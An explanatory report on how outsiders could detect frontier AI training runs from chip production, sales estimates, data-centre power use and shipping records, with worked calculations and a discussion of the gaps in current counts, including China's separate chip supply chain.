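# Tracking frontier AI training through chip supply, data centres and electricity use

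## What a large training run needs: chips, power and time

Frontier AI training means building the most capable artificial-intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer runs a learning procedure on tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A handful of firms make these chips, which run in data centres, warehouse-sized buildings full of computers. A data centre needs heavy cooling equipment and can draw as much electricity as a town. The chips, buildings, cooling and power make up the physical footprint of training, which other people could observe.

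Researchers and some governments hope to use that footprint to find out who is training large models, where, and on what scale. Some people go further and claim that it makes AI training easier to police than bioweapons research. Both ideas depend on how large the footprint is. A training run that needs a gigawatt (a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) is hard to miss, while one that needs a hundred kilowatts is no more conspicuous than an office block.

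### What training is, and why it keeps growing

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output does too. In each training step, the chips take a passage of text, compute the model's prediction of the next word, compare it with the real word, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many such steps over a large share of the text on the internet, the model can continue a passage sensibly. Further rounds of training then enable it to answer questions or write programs.

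Every step of the cycle consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole run, which rises with the number of weights, the amount of text and the number of passes through that text. Recent frontier runs take around 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, that would take about 400 million years.

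No single processor could complete a large training run in a useful time. Developers use clusters, which are thousands of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. AI chips are processors built for the kind of arithmetic that training requires, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends. After training, the same sort of hardware runs the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. A single answer takes far less computation than training. Ostrovsky estimates some 100 trillion operations per answer, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP equals about a trillion answers. But popular services answer so many requests that inference uses a large share of the world's AI chips.

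Developers buy more compute because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found scaling laws, which show that as compute, data and the number of weights grow together, the model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly, by roughly the same fraction with each tenfold increase. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) caution in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the laws predict this error well, but skill at a particular task, such as arithmetic, can appear suddenly. Researchers still dispute how much of that suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring.

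Sastry and colleagues estimated that the compute used to train notable models rose 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth for frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres, and it is the source of much of what outsiders know about the scale of training. Better chips explain only a small part of the increase. Performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth has therefore come from developers buying more hardware and running it for longer, which is why training has a footprint worth tracking.

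Individual training runs may not keep growing so smoothly. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, points to two OpenAI models from 2025: GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing, and GPT-5, which followed that summer. Each earlier model in the GPT series had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern, which would have required about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI's computing capacity kept growing, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), using the company's own disclosures, records about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A developer with a huge cluster is not necessarily training a huge model on it, because much of the capacity has other uses. Roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 capacity served research and training, and the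 other half served inference. For the three developers that Ostrovsky compares, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research spending on compute, and the rest went on experiments and on models that were never released.

### Why anyone outside the company wants to know

Until a US executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) asked developers to report their largest runs, only the companies knew the details, and the US government typically learned of a new model when the public did. Foreign governments, which have fewer developers on their own soil, know less and may fear more. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of an arms race in which each major power assumes the worst about the others. It sees a remedy in verification, which means checking whether parties to a rule or treaty are complying with it. Besides catching and deterring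 violations, verification would let a state that complies prove it to its rivals.

Most product regulation deals with sale and use, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to look at the training of AI models as well. First, a finished model is a file, and someone who copies or steals it can run it on relatively few chips, which are far harder to find than the cluster that trained it. Second, some harms do not depend on wide use, since one copy that helped to design a pathogen would be enough. They conclude that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the most severe risks, and that regulators can observe the most at the training stage, where hardware is concentrated. This argument assumes that severe risks come mainly from models with large training compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note an exception in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. AlphaFold 2, which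 surpassed human performance at predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A compute threshold (an amount of training compute or cluster capacity above which a rule applies) would miss a dangerous specialised model of that size unless it were set so low that it also covered thousands of harmless models.

Reading what the developer publishes is a simpler way to learn the size of a training run, but it works less and less often. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and rated its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine. For many of the others, the developer had disclosed so little that Epoch worked backwards from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose training compute was known, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took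 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, and labels that estimate low-precision. Physical evidence can therefore improve on estimates like these without being very exact.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute offers a better way to govern AI than the other things a developer needs, because of four properties. Compute is detectable, because a large run needs thousands of chips in a large building with a large power supply. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and each has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Its supply chain is also concentrated, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

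Data and algorithms differ from chips because they are information. Once a paper describes a training method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government discovered this in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Two developers can also use the same algorithm at once, which they can't do with a chip. Researchers' skill, a fourth input, is hard to measure (citation counts are a poor guide to who can build a frontier model), and a free society rightly limits how far it may monitor people. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs and the finished model as follows.

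| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and some of the experts have a stake in the issue. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues, who wrote the shorter summary of the paper, say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason. They also warn that a government able to monitor and ration compute could use that power to invade privacy or entrench itself.

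The ranking looks right, since chips are surely easier to find than ideas, but "high" detectability is vaguer. The term was fair for the clusters the authors had in mind, which had tens of thousands of chips and used tens of megawatts, though they note that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial facilities. Whether it also fits a smaller run has to be calculated.

### From operations to chips

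The first formula connects training compute with hardware and time:

*C = N × s × u × t*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *s* is the top speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. The remaining factor, *u*, is utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a real workload achieves. It is always well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and faults occasionally stop the whole run.

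The usual reference chip for *s* is Nvidia's H100, which was used to train many of the large models of 2024 and 2025. Its top speed is 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s with eight-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that for calculations in which the chip skips over zeros, but training does not normally benefit from this. To compare clusters built from different chips, researchers divide each cluster's total chip speed by the speed of one H100, which gives its capacity in H100-equivalents.

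Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on H100s, using eight-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. Each chip performs about 7.9×10^14 useful operations a second (40% of its 1.979×10^15 peak), or 6.2×10^21 over the run. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 16,000 chips.

That many chips would be a lot for a university but not for a leading laboratory. By Epoch's median estimate, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the example run would have occupied about 1% of them. The largest data centre that Epoch knew of in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million. If the whole site could be used to train one model at 40% utilisation, which is optimistic, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day.

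### From chips to megawatts

The second formula turns chips into electricity:

*P = N × p × o × PUE*

*P* is the whole facility's peak power demand, and *N* is again the number of chips. The other three factors correspond to layers of equipment around the chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. It shares a server with seven others and with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. The whole server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so *p*, the server power per chip, is about 1.3 kilowatts. The IT overhead, *o*, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches that link them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres sets it at 1.14. Multiplying *N*, *p* and *o* gives the IT power, the power drawn by all the computing equipment. The last factor, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. It accounts for cooling, lighting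 and losses in the electrical equipment. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

The servers for the example's 16,000 chips need about 21 megawatts, and all the computing equipment, servers included, needs about 24. Cooling and other overheads bring the site's total to between 29 and 34 megawatts. Thirty megawatts is the average consumption of about 25,000 American homes, by Ostrovsky's figure for household use.

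Mixing power figures from different layers can give the wrong chip count. In the example, the chips use between a third and two fifths of the site's power, in line with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which puts the share at about 40% in frontier data centres. Dividing the site's 30 megawatts by the 700 watts each chip uses would give 43,000 chips, more than twice the real number.

Day-to-day electricity meter readings are usually below peak power, because the average draw during training is typically about three quarters of the peak, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 30-megawatt site would use roughly 50 gigawatt-hours over its 90 days.

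### The same sums backwards

An outside observer usually has to estimate the largest model a site could train from the site's size. A 10-megawatt site can run about 5,000 H100s, at 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts per chip including all overheads. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips can perform about 3×10^25 FLOP.

With H100s and eight-bit numbers, a data centre of 6 or 7 megawatts, small by the standards of 2026, could match Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute in three months. Whether training can be detected therefore depends heavily on which models one wants to detect. The largest run in the world has an enormous footprint, but a search for every run as large as the frontier of three years earlier has to include sites that nobody would pick out for their size.

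Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, is a useful test of the formulas because Epoch AI lists it as the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Under the example's assumptions, a run of that size needs five times as many chips and five times as much power as the example, or about 80,000 H100s and 150 megawatts.

Epoch also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours of chip time. Dividing its estimate of total operations by that chip time gives 5.6×10^14 useful operations per chip per second, which is 29% of the eight-bit top speed rather than the 40% used in the example. At that rate, a run on 80,000 chips would have lasted about 128 days. To finish in 90, xAI would have needed about 114,000 chips and, using Epoch's figures for overheads, a peak of nearly 195 megawatts. Epoch's electricity estimate of 310 gigawatt-hours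 implies an average of a little under 145 megawatts over the same 90 days. The mismatch shows how easily a plausible guess at utilisation can put the result out by 40%, not that the formulas are wrong. The data are also uncertain, because Epoch based the Grok 4 figures largely on public statements by xAI, which it says are often vague.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption of the example at a time, for the same 10^26 FLOP on H100s. The range in the last column comes from the two values of PUE.

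| Assumption changed | Chips | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| None (90 days, 40% utilisation, eight-bit) | 16,000 | 29–34 MW |
| Sixteen-bit numbers | 32,000 | 58–67 MW |
| Utilisation of 30% | 22,000 | 39–45 MW |
| Utilisation of 50% | 13,000 | 23–27 MW |
| Run of 30 days | 49,000 | 87–101 MW |
| Run of 180 days | 8,100 | 14–17 MW |
| Run of 270 days | 5,400 | 10–11 MW |

A number stored in sixteen binary digits (bits) is more precise than one stored in eight, but it takes up twice the space, and an H100 processes it at half the speed. Training in eight bits is harder to get right because small rounding errors can build up, but to the best of Epoch's knowledge most frontier runs now use it. Utilisation is measured against a chip's top speed in a particular format, so the figure depends on which format is assumed. The 29% above assumes that xAI trained Grok 4 in eight bits. If it used sixteen,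 utilisation would be 57% for the same chips doing the same work.

Run length has the widest range of the three, and a developer can choose it. A two-year run is mathematically possible but uneconomic, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later, with better ones, can overtake one who started earlier and is still training. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making sense for this reason, with a plausible range of six to fourteen months. The time that frontier models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend it will reach the limit around 2027. The limit applies only to developers racing others to the frontier, since a developer content with an older level of capability has less reason to hurry.

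When the assumptions vary together, the power needed for the same amount of training compute can differ by a factor of about thirty. A 30-day run using 16-bit numbers at 30% utilisation needs about 130,000 chips and as much as 270 megawatts. A 270-day run using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation needs 4,300 chips and 8 or 9 megawatts. An observer who knows only how much power a site draws therefore cannot tell what it trained, but can put an upper limit on what it could train in a given period.

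In the ten years that Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* covers, more efficient hardware cut the power needed for a given amount of training compute twelvefold. Simpler number formats cut it a further eightfold and longer runs a further fourfold, for a combined reduction of nearly 400 times. Because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, H100-equivalents measure computing capacity but not power use. If Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents were actual H100s, they would need more than 2.6 gigawatts, whereas Epoch describes the largest data centres as approaching one.

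Power per run has still gone up, because training compute grew faster than all the savings. The second formula gives the expected rate. If compute grows four- or fivefold a year, while chips do about 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy and runs last about 1.4 times as long, power should grow between 2 and 2.6 times. Epoch AI measured growth of 2.2 times a year, with the largest runs above 100 megawatts by 2025. Together with EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, it forecast that the largest run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. It did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much electricity, and it noted that some developers already train one model on chips at several separate sites, which is called distributed training. The largest run of 2030 might therefore be spread over several sites rather than housed in the largest building. Meanwhile, the power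 needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

### Where a run could show

Each quantity in the two formulas leaves evidence somewhere between the chip factory and the finished model. Production gives the first evidence of the number of chips. Nearly every advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one chip (TSMC calls its version CoWoS). Few firms can supply either, and their output limits *N* worldwide. Once chips are delivered, sales and customs records give some idea of how many each buyer has. A chip registry, a record of who holds each chip and where, updated at every transfer, would give a better one.

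The third point is the building that houses the chips. Permits describe it, and analysts estimate its IT power from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment. A state can take such photographs from outside another state's territory without asking permission; diplomats call such methods national technical means. The fourth point is electricity use, which could show how much power the site draws and over how many weeks. The last is what the chips are computing. The first four points give estimates of *N*, *P* and perhaps *t*, but *C* also depends on utilisation, the number format and whether the chips were training a model at all, and that information is inside the machines.

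## Who makes advanced AI chips, and how their output can be counted

A government can try to find out how many AI chips exist by searching for the data centres where they run or by counting them as they leave the factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer to track the chips through the supply chain. That supply chain is narrow, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find and developers can spread a training run over several of them.

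The best-known AI chip companies design their chips and have other companies manufacture them. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about two thirds of the total for five designers. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei with 132,000. The four American designers depend on the same few manufacturers, so an observer of those manufacturers would see nearly all of the designers' output.

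### From lithography machine to server

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer, one layer at a time, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. The most advanced machines, which only ASML sells, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML ships a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus. An observer could count them as they leave ASML and again at the plants that receive them.

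The number of EUV machines limits how many advanced wafers the world can process, but this sets only a loose upper limit on AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12% of the advanced processor output of 2025. Most of the rest went into phones and other computers. The upper limit implied by the number of machines is therefore roughly eight times the number of AI chips these companies made.

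TSMC turns the wafers into processors. It makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Its most advanced plants are mainly in Taiwan, with a newer one in Arizona. An inspector at one of these plants would need to count the wafers and know which design was on each. An H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer. If half of them worked, the 16,000 H100s that can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would come from about 530 wafers. In a plant that processes 50,000 wafers a month, the inspector could detect that many missing wafers only if the count were accurate to within about 1%.

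Three firms make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Its output can be counted in stacks, and each AI chip design uses a fixed number of them. Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory's share of that spending rose from 52% at the start of that period to 63% at the end, while the processors' share stayed at 13–14%.

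Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC for advanced packaging at comparable scale or yield (the share of finished parts that work). The packaging line is probably the best place to count AI chips, because nearly everything that passes through it is one. The same four designers that used 12% of advanced processor output in 2025 used over 90% of the CoWoS packaging capacity and, by value, over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory.

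After packaging, the chips go into servers. The most common system for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's, is a rack of 72 chips. Racks are easy to count, but many more firms build them than package the chips. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers sold ready-built by Nvidia brought in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled most of the other servers.

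Because so few plants matter before that last step, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and that governments could halt production if this tracking failed. They consider only whether these measures are technically feasible. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States would have to let the inspectors in, and a halt would also stop production for companies that had broken no rules.

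### Working back from revenue

No such inspectors exist, so outsiders mostly start from company accounts. The fullest public attempt is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that goes back to 2022 for Nvidia and starts later for other designers. For Nvidia, the calculation for each model in each quarter is:

*chips sold = revenue from AI computing × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price*

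Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It estimates each chip model's share from what Nvidia tells investors, and gets prices from press reports and analysts.

Estimates of how many Hopper chips Nvidia has sold, a generation that includes the H100, depend heavily on the assumed price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold four million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean five million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. The difference of 800,000 chips is far more than any known training run has used.

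The model's final figure is 4.3 million Hoppers, slightly above Huang's four million, and 2.54 million Blackwells, below his three million. The combined total is within about 2% of his, but there are two reasons to discount this agreement. First, a Blackwell chip does more than twice as many operations per second as an H100, so the 460,000 missing Blackwells could equal about a million H100s, or fewer if part of the gap consists of cheaper, slower versions. Second, Epoch AI partly fitted the Hopper estimate to Nvidia's disclosure. In January 2026 it fixed a programming error, found that the corrected model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, and raised its price assumptions slightly to compensate.

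Google's TPUs have no market price, because until 2026 Google bought them only for itself. Epoch AI instead estimates their number from the AI revenue reported by Broadcom, which does the detailed design work and places the orders with TSMC. It estimates how much of that revenue comes from Google, then divides it by an estimated price per chip, made up of the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. The result is sensitive to which TPUs Google was buying at the time. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, mainly to reflect a faster move to newer models, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, while its estimate of their total computing capacity rose by 36%.

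Epoch AI called its estimates of Amazon's chips its weakest. In a note in the January 2026 edition of its sales table, it said it was relatively confident that Amazon had received more than two million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. In March, it switched to figures that Amazon had disclosed and cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a correction by a factor of 1.8. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in the database extend about 1.5 times above and below the central estimate, but Epoch AI had published no interval for Trainium2.

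### Working forward from components

Estimates of packaging and memory supply can be used to check these figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a database launched in May 2026, estimates how many parts each designer's chips needed, allowing for defects, and compares the result with estimates of total supply. If the chips needed more packaging than TSMC could have provided, at least one of the estimates would be wrong. The check is only partly independent, because errors in the chip sales estimates also affect the calculation of how many parts were needed.

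An independent count would work in the opposite direction, from component output to chips. Suppose a packaging line finishes 10,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 30 packages, and 90% of the packages work (round numbers, for illustration). The line then makes 270,000 chips a month. If the customer switches to a design twice as large, the same line makes 135,000, although those chips may well have more computing capacity in total. The observer therefore needs to know which chip design is on the wafers as well as the number of wafers.

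Memory spending gives an even less precise count of chips. Epoch AI's component estimates imply that about $30 billion was spent on high-bandwidth memory for AI chips in 2025. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI gives as the usual price, that would have bought 1.5 to 3 billion gigabytes. This is enough for 11 to 21 million H200s, an upgraded H100 with 141 gigabytes, but only half as many of the newest Blackwells, which have about twice as much memory. The resulting range of 5 to 21 million chips is too wide to be useful. A count of stacks from the three memory makers, with a list of the chip designs they went into, would give a much narrower range, but the makers would have to cooperate.

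### The newest totals

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, before overheads for servers and buildings. By May, with sales to the end of 2025 included, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave a total of about 20 million.

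Not all of those chips were running. A chip counts as sold when the vendor books the revenue, which may happen when it reaches a server assembler. Installation can take weeks or months more. If the delay averages three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025; if it averages six, about 12 million were. A count of the chips installed in all data centres at that time might therefore have found 4 to 8 million fewer H100-equivalents than the sales figures implied, even if no chips were hidden.

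The total for the end of 2025 is out of date. Epoch AI finds that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it expected two- to threefold growth in 2026, which would bring the stock to between 40 and 60 million by the end of the year. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with that growth. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $89 billion in a single quarter. Revenue for the three quarters to October 2025 totalled $131 billion.

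### The production balance

Production and ownership figures can be combined into a balance, much as an auditor reconciles a warehouse's deliveries with what is on the shelves:

*unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips retired − chips traced to an owner*

Koopmanschap and Barten work this out from Epoch AI's data, leaving out retirements.

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to named companies | 15.7 |
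| Remainder | 4.5 |
| of which bought by Chinese customers | 1.12 |
| of which bought by others | 3.36 |

These figures are labelled as chips, but they are in H100-equivalents. The total matches Epoch's total in that unit, and the Chinese figure of 1.12 million is 5.5% of it, which agrees with the "just over 5%" of world computing power that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes to Chinese companies. The Chinese figure cannot be a count of chips, because sales of just two product lines exceed it. Epoch AI's sales table shows that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s, a slowed-down model made for China, in 2024, and that Huawei sold about 337,500 Ascend chips in the first nine months of that year. Together these come to 1.3 million chips but only about 280,000 H100-equivalents, because an H20 counts for only 0.15 of an H100.

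The choice between counting H100-equivalents and counting physical chips matters, for example, when chips are scrapped. Epoch AI does not subtract scrapped chips and argues that the effect is small. That is true in H100-equivalents, because all the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 come to about 221,000, or 1% of the total. But they are about 700,000 physical chips, and a chip registry would have to account for each one.

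Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips rather than tracking each one, so "traced to an owner" overstates the certainty. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, adjusted for what each company spends on buildings and equipment. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Ascends to China. On these assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that the five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that Google alone held about a quarter.

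The split among the five is fairly rough. Meta announced in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. Omdia, a research firm, later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it met the plan.

The remainder is calculated by subtracting the large customers' estimated shares from total sales, so it is not a count of missing chips. Most of it probably belongs to businesses that openly advertise their services. Epoch AI thinks the most important group is the "neoclouds", dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, probably owned more computing capacity at the end of 2025 than xAI, whose two Memphis data centres had about 550,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave alone may therefore account for a sixth of the 3.36 million. Other owners include national laboratories, companies that prefer their own hardware,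 and projects backed by non-US governments.

Bookkeeping errors can also change the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "other" category, which had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million with more work, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It's a reasonable guess at how many chips have no identifiable buyer, but it doesn't limit the size of a hidden cluster, because well-known owners, whose chips are in the 15.7 million, could also run an undeclared one. A cloud company is listed as the owner of its chips whoever rents them. Chips that smugglers take to China were first sold to somebody elsewhere, so they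 may be counted in either figure. The ownership data also leave out some chips, including those that Epoch AI says Microsoft and Meta design for themselves in smaller numbers.

None of these estimates is accurate to 1%, and 1% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough for twelve simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. A production balance built from public data can show that a country does not have ten million chips, but it is too imprecise to show whether somebody has an extra 16,000, about enough for one of these runs. Detecting that many would require a balance based on serial numbers rather than revenue.

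### China's second supply chain

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can make their processors. US-led export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older lithography machines with longer-wavelength light and exposes each wafer several times to draw the finer lines. This is slower and tends to spoil more chips. None of the three established makers of high-bandwidth memory is Chinese, so the memory has to come from imports, stockpiles or domestic firms such as CXMT that are trying to catch up.

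Estimates of Huawei's output are poorer than those for Nvidia because Huawei publishes no comparable revenue. Epoch AI therefore combines estimates from outside analysts. Its sales table lists 100,000 Ascend 910Bs for each of the first three quarters of 2024, with a range of 87,500 to 125,000. The identical figures suggest that little was known about the timing. For the newer 910C, the table lists 12,500 a quarter, with a range of 6,250 to 25,000, so the top of the range is four times the bottom. Epoch AI warns in a note against taking the ranges too literally.

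Converting these chips to H100-equivalents adds more uncertainty. In the same table, a 910B counts as about 0.35 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.77. The 132,000 H100-equivalents that Voronoi gives for Huawei in the last quarter of 2025 could be about 170,000 chips if all were 910Cs, or more than 370,000 if all were 910Bs. These conversions use advertised top speeds, and Epoch AI cautions that real performance may differ.

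Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, after the US tightened its export controls and official sales of Nvidia's H20 stopped. Nvidia has since resumed exports on a small scale. According to The Next Web, its first H200 sales under a new US licence made up less than 1% of the quarter's $89 billion in revenue. At around $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 36,000 chips. Huawei's output is growing, but it was about 3% of what the five designers sold at the end of 2025.

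A count that depends on TSMC misses this second chain. Epoch AI's component data cover processors made at TSMC and the chips of four American designers, so the estimates for Huawei have no cross-check from the component side. The omission hardly affects the world total, but it matters a lot for an agreement between the United States and China, because all the missing output is Chinese and China's compliance is what Washington would most want to check. One quarter's production of 132,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for eight simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, if the chips performed as advertised.

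### Could an advanced chip plant be secret?

A production count would be much less useful if someone could build a plant in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten rule this out for frontier AI chips today because such a plant would be too large and complex to hide during construction, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. They cite no source for the claim.

A plant that uses EUV machines would be hard to keep secret. Only one company sells the machines. It knows its customers, and the machines cannot run for long without its engineers and parts. The plant would also cost billions of dollars and need a steady supply of specialised chemicals. Its chips would need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which only a few firms can provide. All of these transactions would have to stay secret for years, and a leak from any one supplier would be enough to reveal the plant.

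The case against a secret plant is weaker for chips like the Ascend, which don't need EUV machines. The older lithography machines used to make them are far more numerous. Several companies have sold them over the years, and thousands are already in use for ordinary chips. An agreement that tracked only EUV machines would miss these older ones. The resulting chips are slower but still useful. By Epoch AI's conversion, about 46,000 Ascend 910Bs would match the advertised speed of 16,000 H100s. This does not make a secret plant likely, since the plant would still be big and would still need memory and packaging. But the claim that such a plant is infeasible is well supported only for the best chips, and is merely plausible for the next tier down.

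Koopmanschap and Barten concede that covert plants would become feasible if a compute threshold fell far enough for simpler chips to matter. But they argue that at any given threshold a chip plant is bigger and easier to find than the data centre it would supply, so a search for hidden data centres would fail before a search for hidden plants did. That seems right. But SMIC's plants are not secret, and outsiders still cannot estimate Huawei's output of one chip model to within a factor of four. For a count of chips, unknown output from known plants is a more pressing problem than hidden plants. Satellite photographs show the building but not how many working chips it produces. Counting those would require inspectors inside the plant, or plant records that another government was prepared to believe.

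## Following chips from the factory to the data centre

A production count gives the number of chips that leave the factory, but not who has them a year later. To find that out, investigators have to follow the chips through several changes of owner. A complete chip registry would make this much easier, but no government has one, so they rely on records that companies and customs offices keep for their own purposes.

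### The paper trail

According to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), manufacturers often burn a serial number into each AI chip, which an inspector can read electronically or off the hardware. After packaging, most chips go to a server maker, whose servers have serial numbers of their own. Some servers go straight to a large cloud company. Others pass through a distributor, and perhaps a reseller, before a technician installs them in a rack.

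| Step | Typical records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant | Chip serial numbers, delivery notes | Packaging firm, chip designer |
| Server maker | Server serial numbers, parts lists, invoices | Server maker |
| Distributor or reseller | Purchase orders, invoices, buyers' statements about the end user | Each dealer separately |
| Border | Customs declarations, export licences | Governments, exporters |
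| Cloud company | Equipment lists, loan documents, warranty contacts | Operator, lenders, server maker |

Each of these documents is easy to over-interpret. An invoice gives a billing address, which may be far from the data centre. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that less than 2% came from products shipped there. Treating billing addresses as locations would have put about $20 billion of products in the wrong place. Companies can legally buy in one country and take delivery in another.

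A customs declaration often gives a destination only for the next leg of the journey, and it normally describes the goods by category and value rather than by serial number. An export licence shows what a government has allowed, which may differ greatly from what a company ships. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped.

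Warranty records can help locate a server years after its sale, because an operator who wants a broken server repaired has to give its serial number and usually an address. This works only for servers that break down and whose owners ask the manufacturer for help.

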